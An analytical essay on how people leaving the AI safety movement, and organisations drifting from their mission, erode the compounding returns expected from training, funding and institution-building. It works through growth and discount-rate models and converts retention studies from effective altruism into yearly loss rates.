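# How far members leaving and organisations drifting erode long-term investment in AI safety

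## What is invested in a safety movement, and how it can be lost

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It covers technical research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and policy work on what companies and governments should do about them. The field is small and still resembles a social movement in some ways. Members recruit one another, sympathetic donors pay for much of the work, and many people joined out of moral concern. The field spends part of its money and time on growth, through courses, fellowships, student groups and new organisations.

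Suppose one such group trains ten people this year. It expects little from them at first, but hopes that in fifteen years they will be senior researchers, civil servants and teachers who have recruited and taught many others. Whether this is a good use of money depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, since results in 2041 are worth little if the important decisions are made in 2029. It also depends on how many of the ten still work on AI safety by then, and on how the organisations that employ them have changed.

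### The compounding argument

People who expect a long wait often defend such training with the compounding argument, the claim that resources put into a movement early multiply by the time anyone needs them. The philosopher Toby Ord set out an early version in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or another equally permanent disaster.) Ord argues that someone who spends a decade on one safety technique may learn later that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Money, political influence and committed people are less exposed to this problem, because a movement can redirect them to whatever turns out to matter. So he recommends building up flexible resources first and leaving most of the specific research for later.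 He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that an early hour of movement building could yield a hundred hours of later work.

Ord offered these numbers as plausible guesses, and a hundredfold return is a lot to expect. A group growing at 10% a year needs about 48 years to grow a hundredfold, and one growing at 25% needs about 21. Those rates are the ends of the range that *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, gives for the past growth of effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible and supplies many of the people in AI safety. Over fifteen years, ten people become 42 at the lower rate and 284 at the higher. If extra departures or anything else cut the higher rate by ten percentage points, to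 15%, ten people become only 81.

The note describes how the growth is supposed to happen. Investors can put money in the stock market or spend it on fundraising, researchers can mentor new researchers, and past insights can guide later research. The note also acknowledges that over long periods the movement may fizzle out, drift in its values or lose its resources, but says these risks "can be priced into our growth rate". That seems right in principle, but the result then depends on how much they lower that rate. Ordinary departures could also be counted twice. Counts of a community's size normally exclude people who have left, so past growth already reflects those departures, though not a collapse that has yet to happen.

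Ord returned to the subject twelve years later in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He thinks that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. His main example is Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He and MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. It is a good example of compounding, though not everyone who joined still gives.

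Some would object to the argument even if nobody ever left. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that only people active now can work on AI that arrives soon, whereas many more will be able to work on AI that arrives late, so each additional person matters more in the early case. In his first simple model, today's effort has no influence on how much others do later, and safety work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI. In his second, today's effort leads to more effort later, and work aimed at late AI is one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. The second model assumes that a 1% increase in the total work done on a problem so far keeps the total 1% higher permanently, which requires the extra recruits to stay, and to recruit others, as reliably as everyone else. Cotton-Barratt called the model's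 assumptions of steady exponential growth probably unrealistic, and noted that they favour work on the late scenario.

Forethought adds that on longer timelines governments and other funders will have had more time to take up the problem, leaving fewer great opportunities for the present community. It also expects that community to have less influence over AI projects by then, particularly if governments run them or if China takes the lead. For both reasons, the movement could matter less even if it grows.

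The training can still be worthwhile. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that people now at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. The compounding argument then applies only to the part of the field's effort whose returns come late, which also has the most years in which to lose people.

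### Four stocks

What the movement hopes to accumulate falls under four headings: people, money, organisations, and knowledge together with reputation.

People are the most obvious investment. They recruit and teach others, and they become more useful with experience. When someone leaves, the movement loses their remaining work and any recruits they would have brought in, but it keeps what they have already contributed. If one of the ten trainees leaves in year eight after teaching five others, the five remain, so the loss is much smaller than if that trainee had left in year one.

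Money grows more slowly but needs less looking after. Ord's 2014 essay assumes a real return of a few percent, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. But the money tends to be concentrated among a few funders. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* named the FTX Foundation and Open Philanthropy as crucial funders of work on AI risk, and the FTX Foundation collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich if AI comes soon, thanks to investments in leading AI companies, but warns that a longer wait makes a crash in those companies' value more likely. Part of the money is therefore most at risk if AI takes longer to arrive, which is when compounding is supposed to help most.

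Organisations hold the other assets together. They pay people, train newcomers and preserve working knowledge that nobody has written down. If an organisation closes, its staff may find similar jobs elsewhere. It can be worse if the organisation survives but changes direction. If a laboratory founded for safety moves into capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful, the staff and money that safety supporters gave it serve a different end, and the loss can exceed the original investment.

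Knowledge is the hardest to lose through departures, since a published result remains available when its author leaves, but it does go out of date. Ord says there were no large language models nine years before his 2026 essay, so research tied to today's systems may have little bearing on those of 2035. Reputation is more fragile. Ord worries that if many years pass without the upheaval safety advocates have warned of, the public may see their ideas as discredited. Cotton-Barratt had a similar worry in 2015 about work that conveys too much confidence that AI is coming soon.

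Growth can itself cause losses. Ord cautioned in a 2014 essay that a movement that expands quickly may change its core values or become more likely to collapse. One cannot simply subtract a separately estimated rate of leaving from the fastest historical growth rate, because each rate might have been different without the other.

### Attrition, value drift and mission drift

Attrition means that people stop taking part in a movement or working on its aims, for any reason, including illness or a better job offer. Value drift is a change over time in what a person cares about or is motivated to do, and is one of several causes of attrition.

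Writers use "value drift" in different senses. The EA Forum wiki entry *Value drift* applies the term to any change in the values of an individual or a community, including changes that can be desirable, since people may grow wiser. Joey Savoie, in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (2018), uses it only for people becoming less motivated to do altruistic things, and explicitly excludes changes of cause or method. That exclusion is reasonable for someone studying altruism in general, but it leaves out a loss that matters to AI safety. A safety researcher who moves to malaria prevention with her altruism intact has not drifted in Savoie's sense, but the safety field has still lost a researcher.

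In a 2020 summary of her undergraduate thesis, Marisa Jurczyk discusses "lifestyle drift", in which a person's circumstances change what they do but not what they believe in. Of the eighteen effective altruists she interviewed, three said they had moved away from the movement's values, but none of the three had left it entirely.

Mission drift occurs when an organisation's conduct moves away from the purpose for which its founders set it up, whether or not its stated purpose changes. The definition is based on conduct because an organisation can keep its charter on its website for years after it has started spending its budget on other things. Competition or a need for funds may be enough to cause mission drift, even if nobody's values change. It can also happen without anyone leaving, so a count of members would not detect it.

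People often confuse three things that can happen to individual members. The first is leaving the community, as when a safety researcher stops going to meetings and no longer identifies with the movement but keeps doing the same research in the same job. The second is leaving the work, as when someone keeps her friends in the movement and still attends its conferences but takes a job in online advertising. The third is changing one's mind for good reasons. A person may study the evidence for years and conclude that the risk is smaller than he thought, or that his line of research cannot reduce it.

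Someone who changes his mind in this way and moves on counts towards attrition, because the field no longer has his labour, but it is less clear whether the field is worse off. In his 2014 essay, Ord treats early course corrections as among the most valuable things a movement can do, and a movement that nobody could be argued out of would be bad at making them. Whether someone left for good reasons is hard to verify, even for the person who left. Jurczyk notes that people tend to think well of whatever values they currently hold, which makes them poor judges of whether a change was an improvement. The practical course is to count the departure as attrition and judge separately whether it harmed the field.

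### Effective altruism as a stand-in for AI safety

*Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (Jurczyk, 2019) describes effective altruism as a movement that aims to use reason and evidence to maximise the good people do. Its members divide their efforts among several causes, chiefly global poverty, animal welfare and threats to humanity's future such as AI. Most of the data on people leaving come from this movement because it surveys its members and keeps lists of those who have pledged to donate, and because some members have publicly worried about their friends dropping out.

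The effective altruism and AI safety communities overlap heavily but are not the same, so a dropout figure for effective altruists can overstate or understate the loss to AI safety. It overstates the loss when a researcher stops calling herself an effective altruist but keeps her job in AI safety. It understates the loss when a member turns from AI to animal welfare, or joins a company to do capabilities work, and still answers surveys as a committed effective altruist. Donation records can also show a loss where the field has gained, as when someone stops giving because she took a pay cut to work on AI safety directly.

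The pressures probably differ as well. A salaried safety researcher has practical reasons to stay that a volunteer or a donor lacks, but also has skills that AI companies will pay a great deal for. Rates from effective altruism are best read as rough evidence of how long people keep up a demanding moral commitment. They are relevant to AI safety, but they don't measure how long people stay in it.

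### From retention to a yearly rate

Studies of people leaving a movement usually report retention, the share of a starting group still involved after a stated time. The starting group is a cohort if its members joined in the same period and researchers track them as a group. One study may cover four years and another nine, so comparing them requires converting retention to a yearly rate.

If 60% of a cohort is still involved after five years, the cohort has lost an average of about 10% of its remaining members each year. The fifth root of 0.6 is about 0.903, so roughly 90% of those present at the start of a year are still there at the end. Starting from 100 people, about 90, 82, 74, 66 and 60 remain at the end of each successive year. Dividing the 40% loss by five gives only 8% a year, which is too low because it ignores that the group shrinks each year. In general, if a share R remains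 after n years, the average yearly loss is 1 − R^(1/n).

The formula gives an average, but the hazard rate, the chance that someone who has not yet left will leave in the next year, may be much higher for newcomers than for veterans. Suppose the ten trainees belong to a cohort with this 60% retention at five years. If the hazard rate is constant, about two of the ten remain after fifteen years. If the cohort instead loses 30% in its first year and just under 4% a year after that, retention at five years is still 60%, but about four of the ten remain after fifteen.

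## Models that set decay against growth

Counting how many of the ten trainees remain after fifteen years leaves out the people they recruit, and the compounding argument depends mostly on those. The simplest model gives every member the same chance of recruiting and the same chance of leaving. Let r be the number of new members that the average member brings in each year, as a fraction of one person, and let δ be the hazard rate. In a group of N members, rN people join and δN leave each year, so the group's size changes by (r − δ)N. Anything that changes in proportion to its own size grows or shrinks exponentially. After t years, one recruit therefore accounts for an average of

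e^((r − δ)t)

active members. That total includes the recruit, if still active, and everyone whose membership traces back to that person.

If r is 15% and δ is 10%, one recruit has become 2.1 members after fifteen years. If r is only 5%, one recruit has become 0.47. The same condition applies to a whole membership. At a constant hazard rate of 10%, people stay for ten years on average, so the group replaces itself only if the average member brings in one other person in that time. At r = 5%, the average member brings in half a person, who brings in a quarter, and so on, and the whole line of recruits adds up to about twenty years of participation. Those years may be well worth funding, but recruitment at this rate doesn't produce compound growth.

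### Growth that members did not cause

A movement's growth rate can be very different from r − δ. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, and in one year 100 leave and 250 join, so it grows by 15%. Only 50 of the newcomers joined because of an existing member, so r − δ is −5%. The other 200 read about AI in the news and would have come anyway. If outsiders keep arriving at 200 a year and the other rates stay the same, the movement has about 2,600 members after fifteen years. Ten extra recruits at the start add fewer than five people to that total, compared with 81 if the 15% growth rate were the return on recruiting.

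People who join the field without being recruited by members don't affect the value of a recruit, because they would come with or without that recruit. Only recruitment that members cause belongs in r, and this is much harder to measure than the total number of people joining. For example, a student who joins after taking a safety course may credit the course, but might have joined a year later without it. As AI becomes more prominent, more people will probably join unprompted, so the field could grow faster while each act of recruitment achieves less.

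### When the hazard rate falls

The formula also assumes a constant hazard rate. If newcomers leave at a higher rate than veterans, members need to recruit less often to replace themselves than the early losses suggest.

An average hazard rate can fall even if no individual becomes more likely to stay. Suppose 60 of 100 recruits are committed and leave at a constant 2% a year, while the other 40 are casual and leave at a constant 30% a year. The casual members leave faster, so committed members make up a growing share of those who remain, and the average rate falls.

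| Years since joining | Still active | Casual members among them | Chance of leaving in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 61 | 11% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 2% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 45 | under 1% | 2.1% |

A researcher who saw only the first five years and assumed a constant rate of leaving would predict 23 remaining members at year fifteen instead of 45. Over a forty-year career, members of the mixed group stay for about 18 years on average, compared with about 10 at the constant rate. The mixed group therefore replaces itself if each member recruits one person every 18 years, rather than every 10, provided that the recruits include the same mix of committed and casual people.

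The table would look much the same if everyone started out equally casual and grew more attached over time, but the two explanations have different practical implications. If attachment grows, mentoring people through their first two years could turn many of them into long-term members. If the people who stay were committed from the start, mentoring may only delay the departure of those who were going to leave, and the movement would do better to recruit people who are already committed. A retention curve cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would have to ask people about their commitment when they join and follow them over time, or mentor some newcomers and not others and see whether the difference lasts.

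Rapid growth also raises the average hazard rate, because it fills a movement with newcomers, who are more likely to leave than established members. If growth then slows, the yearly share of members who leave should fall even without any effort to retain them.

### Drift as a discount rate

Money raises a similar question, and more people have tried to quantify it. Michael Dickens's essay *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020) starts from Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of saving. A donor holds a fund that earns a fixed return and decides how much to spend each year to do the most good in total. Dickens values future people no less than present ones, but he discounts good done later at a yearly rate because saved money may become useless, a government may seize it, its holder may come to use it for something else, or the opportunities to do good with it may get better or worse.

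In the simplest version, every doubling of spending does the same amount of additional good, and the donor should spend a share of the fund each year equal to the discount rate. As with recruits, growth then depends on the difference between two rates, here the return and the discount rate. At a 5% return and a 0.5% discount rate, the donor spends 0.5% a year and the fund grows by about 4.5%. If the discount rate is 10% instead, the donor spends 10% a year and the fund shrinks by about 5%.

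These two discount rates are Dickens's estimates of value drift, 0.5% a year for institutions and about 10% for individuals. Money earning 7% a year doubles about every decade and so grows roughly a thousandfold in a century, as Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, points out in the podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Over that century, a yearly drift rate of 0.5% reduces the expected gain to about 620-fold. At 10% a year, the donor can expect less than 3% of the original sum to reach its purpose.

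Neither estimate has strong evidence behind it. The 10% figure comes from two surveys of effective altruists and a poll of one person's contacts. These sources counted people who had stopped taking part or stopped reporting donations, which is attrition rather than value drift. Dickens also mentions a survey in which wealthier people drifted less, so the rate per dollar may be lower than the rate per person.

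The 0.5% for institutions rests largely on an estimate Trammell gave on the same podcast. After what he called a "cursory look" at foundations and other institutions of roughly the past thousand years, he suggested 0.5% a year for those that were intended to last and had well-defined values. That figure combines value drift with expropriation (the seizure of an institution's assets). Dickens found some support in an estimate that nations also have a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year. Expropriation can't account for much of the total, because only two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, seized assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018, a rate of less than 0.1% a year.

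A commenter on the essay objected that an institution can survive for centuries by giving up its original values. The Catholic Church promotes quite different things today than it did in the eleventh century, and the United States government of 2020 has little in common with the Articles of Confederation.

The objection is strong, because counting surviving institutions reveals mission drift only when it ends in closure. The true rate of drift must be higher than the rate of disappearance, but nobody has measured how much higher.

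Dickens also suggested that drift might become rarer over time, because organisations that keep their values would gain power over those that don't. The same reader doubted this, because an organisation that stays true to its purpose is at a disadvantage when competing with others that do not. Dickens replied that an organisation would also have to spend more slowly than its wealth grows. That might work for an endowment, but a safety organisation that has to hire staff and publish research can't save most of its income.

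The essayist Gwern, in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, disputes Trammell's optimism about long-lived charities more broadly. He argues that most failed charities did not close on a date their founders had planned, and that no legal structure reliably keeps a charity going for centuries. Dickens conceded in a follow-up, *Reverse Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, that one can only speculate about the risk of value drift, and proposed working backwards from the discount rates that people typically use. This method would start from something observable, but it is hard to see how one could use ordinary investors' impatience to estimate how often a safety charity changes course.

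### Sudden and gradual drift

Adding drift to a discount rate treats the drift as sudden and complete. If the rate is d% without drift, and the holder has an x% chance each year of running off with the money, the rate becomes (d + x)%. The donor should wait another year if returns and new knowledge are worth more than that. If values instead are certain to shift a little every year, the advice can reverse, even if the first year's loss is the same.

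Suppose a new trustee takes over a fund each year, and one of them must spend it all in one go, no later than the fifth year. Spending it today would do 100 points of good. Each year of waiting adds 3 points because trustees learn more about what works, but it also passes the decision to someone with slightly different values. Each trustee judges the resulting loss by her own values, and it rises with the square of the delay: 2 points for one year, 8 for two and 18 for three. Every trustee would therefore like to wait one year, for a net gain of 1 point. Waiting two years would leave her 2 points worse off than spending at once.

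To see what happens, work backwards from the deadline:

- The fourth trustee passes the fund on, since the fifth has to spend it.
- The third knows that the fourth would pass it on. Waiting would mean a delay of two years, so she spends the money herself.
- The second passes it to the third.
- The first knows that the second would pass it on, so she spends everything immediately.

The first trustee would have preferred the second to spend the money, but she can't make him do it. In another version of the example, a 2% yearly chance that a trustee absconds replaces the gradual shift. Any trustee who hasn't absconded has exactly the first one's values and will follow her plan. The fund has about a 92% chance of being intact after four years, when it would do 112 points of good. Its expected value is therefore 103 points, so she waits.

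The result depends on the squared cost. If the cost rose by a constant 2 points a year, every trustee would pass the fund on until the deadline. The result also depends on the first trustee being unable to bind her successors. A rule that the second trustee must spend the money would give the first trustee the extra point, even though it would not stop anyone's values from changing.

Drift can also be temporary, with values swinging around a stable average. A trustee whose values are close to the average can safely pass the fund on, but one with unusual views has a reason to spend it before a more typical successor takes over. An unrepresentative board at a safety organisation could therefore do lasting damage in a short time if it can make irreversible decisions.

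These models treat drift as a loss by the standards of whoever holds the money now. Wiblin and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that a foundation may fail by staying faithful to a founder whose moral views were badly mistaken.

### Investing to give later

In *The case for investing to give later* (2020), Sjir Hoeijmakers asked whether a donor with less than $100 million should invest for a few years before giving. He was working on a possible long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge, an organisation that researches where to donate. He assumed that a skilled investor could earn 7% a year after inflation. Like Dickens, he put drift among individual effective altruists at about 10%, but he thought a strongly committed donor could cut it to 2% by placing the money in a legal vehicle for charitable giving and appointing several trustees.

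The legal vehicle matters more than anything the investor is likely to do in the stock market. At a 7% return a year, the expected value of $1,000 to its original purpose after fifteen years is about $2,040 if drift is 2% a year, and about $570 if it is 10%. Savoie argued in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* that if drift is rare, an ordinary savings account is about as good as a donor-advised fund, which commits the money to charity. Hoeijmakers was very unsure of his 2% figure, however, and a movement has no equivalent legal vehicle to keep its recruits from drifting.

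He also considered the risk of losing the money altogether, which he put at about 0.1% to 4% a year. The lower bound came from estimates of existential risk, and the upper bound from the share of American non-profits that cease to exist each year. He thought a patient investor would be much closer to the lower bound. A small safety organisation that depends on yearly grants is probably closer to the upper one. At 4% a year, 54% of organisations survive for fifteen years, compared with 93% at Dickens's 0.5%, and some of the survivors will have drifted.

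Overall, Hoeijmakers estimated that investing multiplies the impact of a donation by about 1.01 after one year and by far more than 10 after ten years. A steady gain of 1% a year would multiply it by only 1.1 over ten years. The rest comes from uncertainty about the rate. For example, if an investment is equally likely to grow by 25% every year or shrink by 15% every year, the average rate is 5%, which would multiply the money by 1.6 over ten years. But the good case multiplies it by 9.3 and the bad case by 0.2, so the average multiple is 4.8.

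The same arithmetic applies to a movement whose r and δ are unknown, and it can make long-term investment look excellent on average when the most likely result is mediocre. The high average depends on the good rate persisting. If the rate switched at random between 25% and −15% from year to year, the average would fall back to 1.6. No movement can grow by 25% a year indefinitely, because it would run out of people to recruit. Hoeijmakers said readers should take his estimates with "a huge grain of salt", and he had already revised some of them after commenters found them too optimistic.

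He accepted that building a movement might beat financial investment, but only if enough people join and enough of them go on to invest too. In the earlier formula, r must exceed δ by more than the return on money after drift, which is about five percentage points with a 7% return and 2% drift.

### Independent and correlated loss

The same average rate of loss can result from people leaving one at a time or all together. Suppose 100 donors each have a 10% chance of dropping out each year. If they decide independently, about 90 will remain after one year, and almost certainly between 80 and 100. If instead they would all leave over a single scandal, which has a 10% chance of happening each year, the average after one year is still 90, but either all 100 remain or none do. After fifteen years, independent departures leave about 21 donors. With the scandal, there is a 21% chance that all 100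 are still giving and a 79% chance that nobody is.

When losses are independent, spreading money over many holders makes the total decline fairly predictable instead of dependent on one person's character, though the average loss stays the same. Spreading money doesn't help with correlated losses, in which one cause affects every holder at once. Twenty foundations that all own shares in the same AI companies will lose money together if those shares crash, and twenty charities with the same reputation may lose their donors together.

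Dickens observed that one person who stops giving almost never threatens a cause, because many others share the same goals. He thought individuals mostly drift independently, though there might be exceptions, such as weakening ties within the community. A commenter suggested the collapse of the whole movement as a large exception, and he agreed that it was plausible. He also noted that one funder, Open Philanthropy, controlled most of the money explicitly committed to effective altruism. Large funders could reduce that concentration by giving money to smaller ones, but he guessed that they don't trust others to keep the same values or choose projects equally well.

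If individuals drift at 10% a year and institutions at 0.5%, dividing an institution's fund among twenty individuals makes a total loss much less likely but greatly increases the expected loss. Dividing it instead among separate institutions in different countries, with different investments and trustees, would avoid most of that increase.

Correlated losses are easy to leave out of a growth rate because they are rare. If one event in fifteen years halves a movement's membership, it reduces the movement's final size as much as an extra 4.6 percentage points of departures every year. A movement growing at 10% a year would need about seven years to recover. It could not recover from an event that removed everyone, because nobody would be left to recruit new members.

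### Organisations that do harm after drifting

So far, the worst that drift can do is reduce a contribution to zero. A safety laboratory that moves into capabilities work can do worse than that. Suppose an organisation contributes +1 a year while it is on mission and −k a year after it drifts, and let p be the chance that it is still on mission. Its expected contribution is

p − k(1 − p),

which is negative once p falls below k/(1 + k). If the harm is as large as the earlier benefit, so that k = 1, the organisation must be more likely than not to be on mission. If the harm is three times as large, the chance must be above 75%.

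If the yearly drift rate m is constant, p is e^(−mt) and the expected contribution turns negative after ln(1 + 1/k)/m years. The table applies this to illustrative drift rates of 0.5%, 4% and 10%, because nobody has measured how often safety organisations become harmful.

| Yearly drift rate | k = 0.25 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 322 years | 139 years | 58 years |
| 4% | 40 years | 17 years | 7 years |
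| 10% | 16 years | 7 years | 3 years |

The expected total stays positive after the yearly contribution turns negative, because it includes the good done in the early years. At 10% drift and k = 1, the total reaches zero after about 16 years. If the organisation also grows by 20% a year, whether or not it has drifted, the total reaches zero sooner, after about 11 years, because the organisation is largest when it is least likely to be on mission.

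An organisation may also close and contribute nothing further. If q is the chance that it is active and harmful, its expected contribution is p − kq, so a founder who fears drift can raise this by making closure more likely than a harmful change of direction. A fixed closing date or a duty to return unspent money could help, although both would also cut short some organisations' good work.

The hardest quantity to estimate is k. It could be well above 1 if commercial success lets a drifted organisation grow much larger than it was as a safety project. It could be close to zero if other companies would have done the same capabilities work at about the same time, since k should include only harm that would not have happened otherwise.

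## Following known groups of members over the years

The 10% yearly drift rate that Dickens and Hoeijmakers used for individuals comes partly from one man's list of 38 acquaintances. Several other people have tried to count how many members left effective altruism, and their results range from almost nobody to almost everybody. Much of the spread comes from differences in their methods and in what they counted as leaving. None of them followed a group made up only of AI safety researchers.

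### Counts by people who knew the members

Joey Savoie had been in the effective altruism movement for about five years when he wrote *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), which looks back at people he met in his first year. He included those who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on it (by taking a giving pledge, say, or running a local group) and had stayed close enough for him to know what became of them. The 16 people in his "50%" group gave away about half their income or were about as dedicated in some other way, such as working long hours for one of the movement's organisations. The 22 people in his "10%" group took effective altruism into account but put other things first.

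After five years, 9 of the 16 were still at around the 50% level and 8 of the 22 at around the 10% level, and nobody had moved up. By Savoie's counts, that is a loss of 44% in the first group and 64% in the second, though his text gives about 30% and 60%. With groups this small, the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The two percentages also measure different things. Someone who slipped from the 50% group could still be giving 10%, while someone who slipped from the 10% group was probably leaving altogether. When a reader asked about this, Savoie replied that, on "a quick look", about three-quarters of those who had left the 50% level were now at 10%. Benjamin Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, calculated from this that only about two of the 16 people in the 50% group had dropped out entirely. That estimate depends on Savoie's quick look, but if it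 is right, dedication makes a much bigger difference than the headline figures suggest.

Savoie suspected that his figures were too low. People who leave a movement tend to lose touch with their friends in it, and would then be missing from his list. Few members had yet reached the age of starting families. Most of the many drifted members he spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic for life. A training programme that asks its graduates whether they plan to stay in AI safety should probably not put much weight on the answers.

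An anonymous reader responded with a different group, the 17 people on the 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that now runs the movement's main conferences and online forum. Using public information, the reader judged that about 75% of the team were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. That implies about four had left, the same number the reader had listed as "unknown". One of those four later returned to work for the Centre. A team member the reader had listed as an organiser in London stopped identifying with the movement.

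Todd, who had been on the 2011 team, counted again in 2020 and found that after nine years three people had left and two more had become less involved. His count of people who had left fell from four to three, even though he thought one more person had left between the two counts. In a group of 17, mistakes about who is still involved can affect the count more than actual departures do.

Another reader found the original 25% loss alarming, reasoning that founders ought to be the most committed people in any movement. A member of the team replied that they had all been students and volunteers in 2011, and that working about five hours a week for a year was enough to be on the list. Team membership is therefore an unreliable measure of commitment, because members' commitment varied widely.

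Todd, who then led 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, reviewed six sets of data. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped working on paths that it commonly considers high-impact. Under this strict definition, a safety researcher who quits the community but keeps her job counts as retained, and so may someone who leaves her safety job but keeps giving to charity.

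Todd's most useful sample was the guest list of a weekend retreat that the Centre held in 2014. The 69 people on it ranged from founders of the movement to people who had only recently heard of it. Six years later, Todd and several colleagues went through the names and counted as still involved anyone doing at least the equivalent of keeping a Giving What We Can pledge. About 10 people, or 14%, had dropped out.

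The people who left had mostly been newer or less engaged. Only one of the 24 people listed as speakers had left, compared with 20% of the 45 others. Twenty of the speakers were working for effective altruist organisations. None of the 14 staff had left, though two had become less involved. If the ten departures had been spread at random across the 69 people, there would be a 7% chance that at most one speaker left, so the contrast is suggestive. It has one advantage over Savoie's, which is that the labels date from 2014 and so could not have been influenced by who later stayed.

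Todd had two other small samples. About 14% of another organisation's early staff had dropped out in six years, a rate similar to the 2011 team's. 80,000 Hours also looked at about 27 people whose career changes it rated most highly, and found that none had dropped out. This is weak evidence of low dropout, because the average person in the group had changed course only about two years earlier, and few people abandon a cause so soon after switching jobs for it. With 27 people, zero departures is also compatible with a true loss of around 10% over the two years. 80,000 Hours was also assessing its own work, using the cases it considered most successful.

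Because of how they define dropping out, these studies may miss one of the losses that people in AI safety fear most. Robert Wiblin, Todd's colleague, explained in the comments that people who took a different job to have a large social impact would probably not count as having dropped out in any of the six data sets, unless the assessors thought their new work "horribly misguided". Savoie likewise ignored changes of cause. A safety researcher who joined a capabilities team because she believed it would do good might well count as retained.

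### Counts from the EA Survey

The EA Survey, the movement's annual questionnaire, reaches many more people than any one person knows. In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford used it in two ways to estimate how many members stay and got very different results.

The first method matched email addresses across surveys. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% gave the same one in 2017 and 15% in 2018. Of those who gave an address in 2017, 27% gave the same one a year later. If everyone who didn't reappear had left, the movement would have been losing between about half and three-quarters of its members every year.

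The 2015 figures themselves suggest that this reading is wrong. If 84% of a group really left within two years, it would be odd for almost nobody to leave in the third. It is more likely that only a minority of continuing members fill in any given survey and use the same address when they do. Suppose that 12% of members leave each year and that 22% of those who remain can be matched in a later survey. Email matching would then find 17% after two years and 15% after three, very close to what Wildeford found, even though 77% and 68% of the group were still involved. (The 27% from 2017 to 2018 would need a higher matching rate, of about 31%.)

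Wildeford's second method, which did not require identifying individuals, compared the number of people who took the 2014 survey with the number in the 2018 survey who said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. Everyone in the first group must also have joined by 2014. Todd reports that the first group had about 1,500 people and the second had 885, or 59% as many. Wildeford summarises this as roughly 60% of members staying for four to five years.

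This is a better method, but it works only if the same share of members answers each survey. Suppose the movement had 3,000 members in 2014 and half of them answered, producing the 1,500 replies. If 59% of the remaining members answered in 2018, the 885 replies came from 1,500 people, and true retention was 50%. If only 40% answered, about 2,200 remained, and retention was 74%. Nobody knows the real response rates, because nobody has a list of all effective altruists. Wildeford pointed out that early members who had skipped the earlier survey might appear in the later one and hide some of the departures.

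The 60% also covers people with very different levels of engagement. Just under half of those who rated their engagement in the 2020 survey put themselves at 4 or 5 out of 5, according to *Engagement*, a chapter by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that analyses the survey. The rest included people with only a mild interest. Todd therefore thought the survey overstated losses among the most engaged, which seems right if his retreat data are reliable.

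Rethink Priorities also found that people who had been involved for longer were considerably more engaged, even after adjusting for age, location and several other characteristics. As with a retention curve, this could mean either that people grow more attached with time or that the less engaged had already left. The researchers can't tell which from the survey, because they could track the average respondent over only 1.3 surveys.

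### Counts from conference and website records

The Centre for Effective Altruism used its own records for *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021). It checked whether several groups of people who had used its services in 2020 had done so again in 2021, up to the time of the analysis. It counted coming to an event, reading a forum post while logged in, donating through its funds, joining an online course and answering the 2020 EA Survey.

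Of 1,091 people who had attended an online conference in 2020, 56% reappeared. The share was 58% among the 568 who said they had already taken a significant step, such as signing a pledge or changing careers, and 70% among the 129 who said they worked for an effective altruist organisation. Of 2,347 people who had read a forum post in 2020, 68% reappeared. The Centre believed, with good reason, that true retention was substantially higher. Someone who read the forum every day without logging in, changed email address or had no use for another conference could still be involved but not be counted.

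The automatic search had failed to find 39 of the conference attendees from effective altruist organisations, so the author looked them up to see how many had really left. Sixteen were still in the same job, and five had moved to another that the author considered effective altruist. The author knew that eight more were still involved. Three had only been volunteers, and the author could find no information about one. The other six seemed to have quit. They were 4.7% of the 129, which gives the Centre's retention figure of 95.3%.

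This check shows how badly automatic matching can mislead, since most of the people it had lost track of were still there. But 95.3% is not the share who kept their jobs, because the other 90 people counted as retained if they had left any trace in the Centre's records, and nobody looked them up. Someone who resigned in January and read one forum post in February would have counted.

The Centre noted that its figure was almost identical to the 95.6% yearly retention implied by Todd's estimate for people at this level of engagement. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because six departures out of 129 are compatible with a true yearly loss of anything from about 2% to 10%. Over five years, those rates would produce total losses of 10% and 41%. Todd's estimate was also for people becoming less involved, which includes many who never leave.

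### The results as yearly rates

The table converts each result to an average yearly loss, using the formula 1 − R^(1/n) where the study covers more than one year.

| Group | What counted as a loss | Years | Share lost | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 acquaintances at the 50% level | Falling clearly below it | 5 | 44% | 10.9% |
| The same 16 | Dropping out entirely | 5 | about 12.5% | 2.6% |
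| 22 acquaintances at the 10% level | Falling clearly below it | 5 | 64% | 18.3% |
| 17 members of the 2011 team, first count | No sign of continuing dedication | 6.5 | 24% | 4.0% |
| The same 17, Todd's recount | Dropping out | 9 | 18% | 2.1% |
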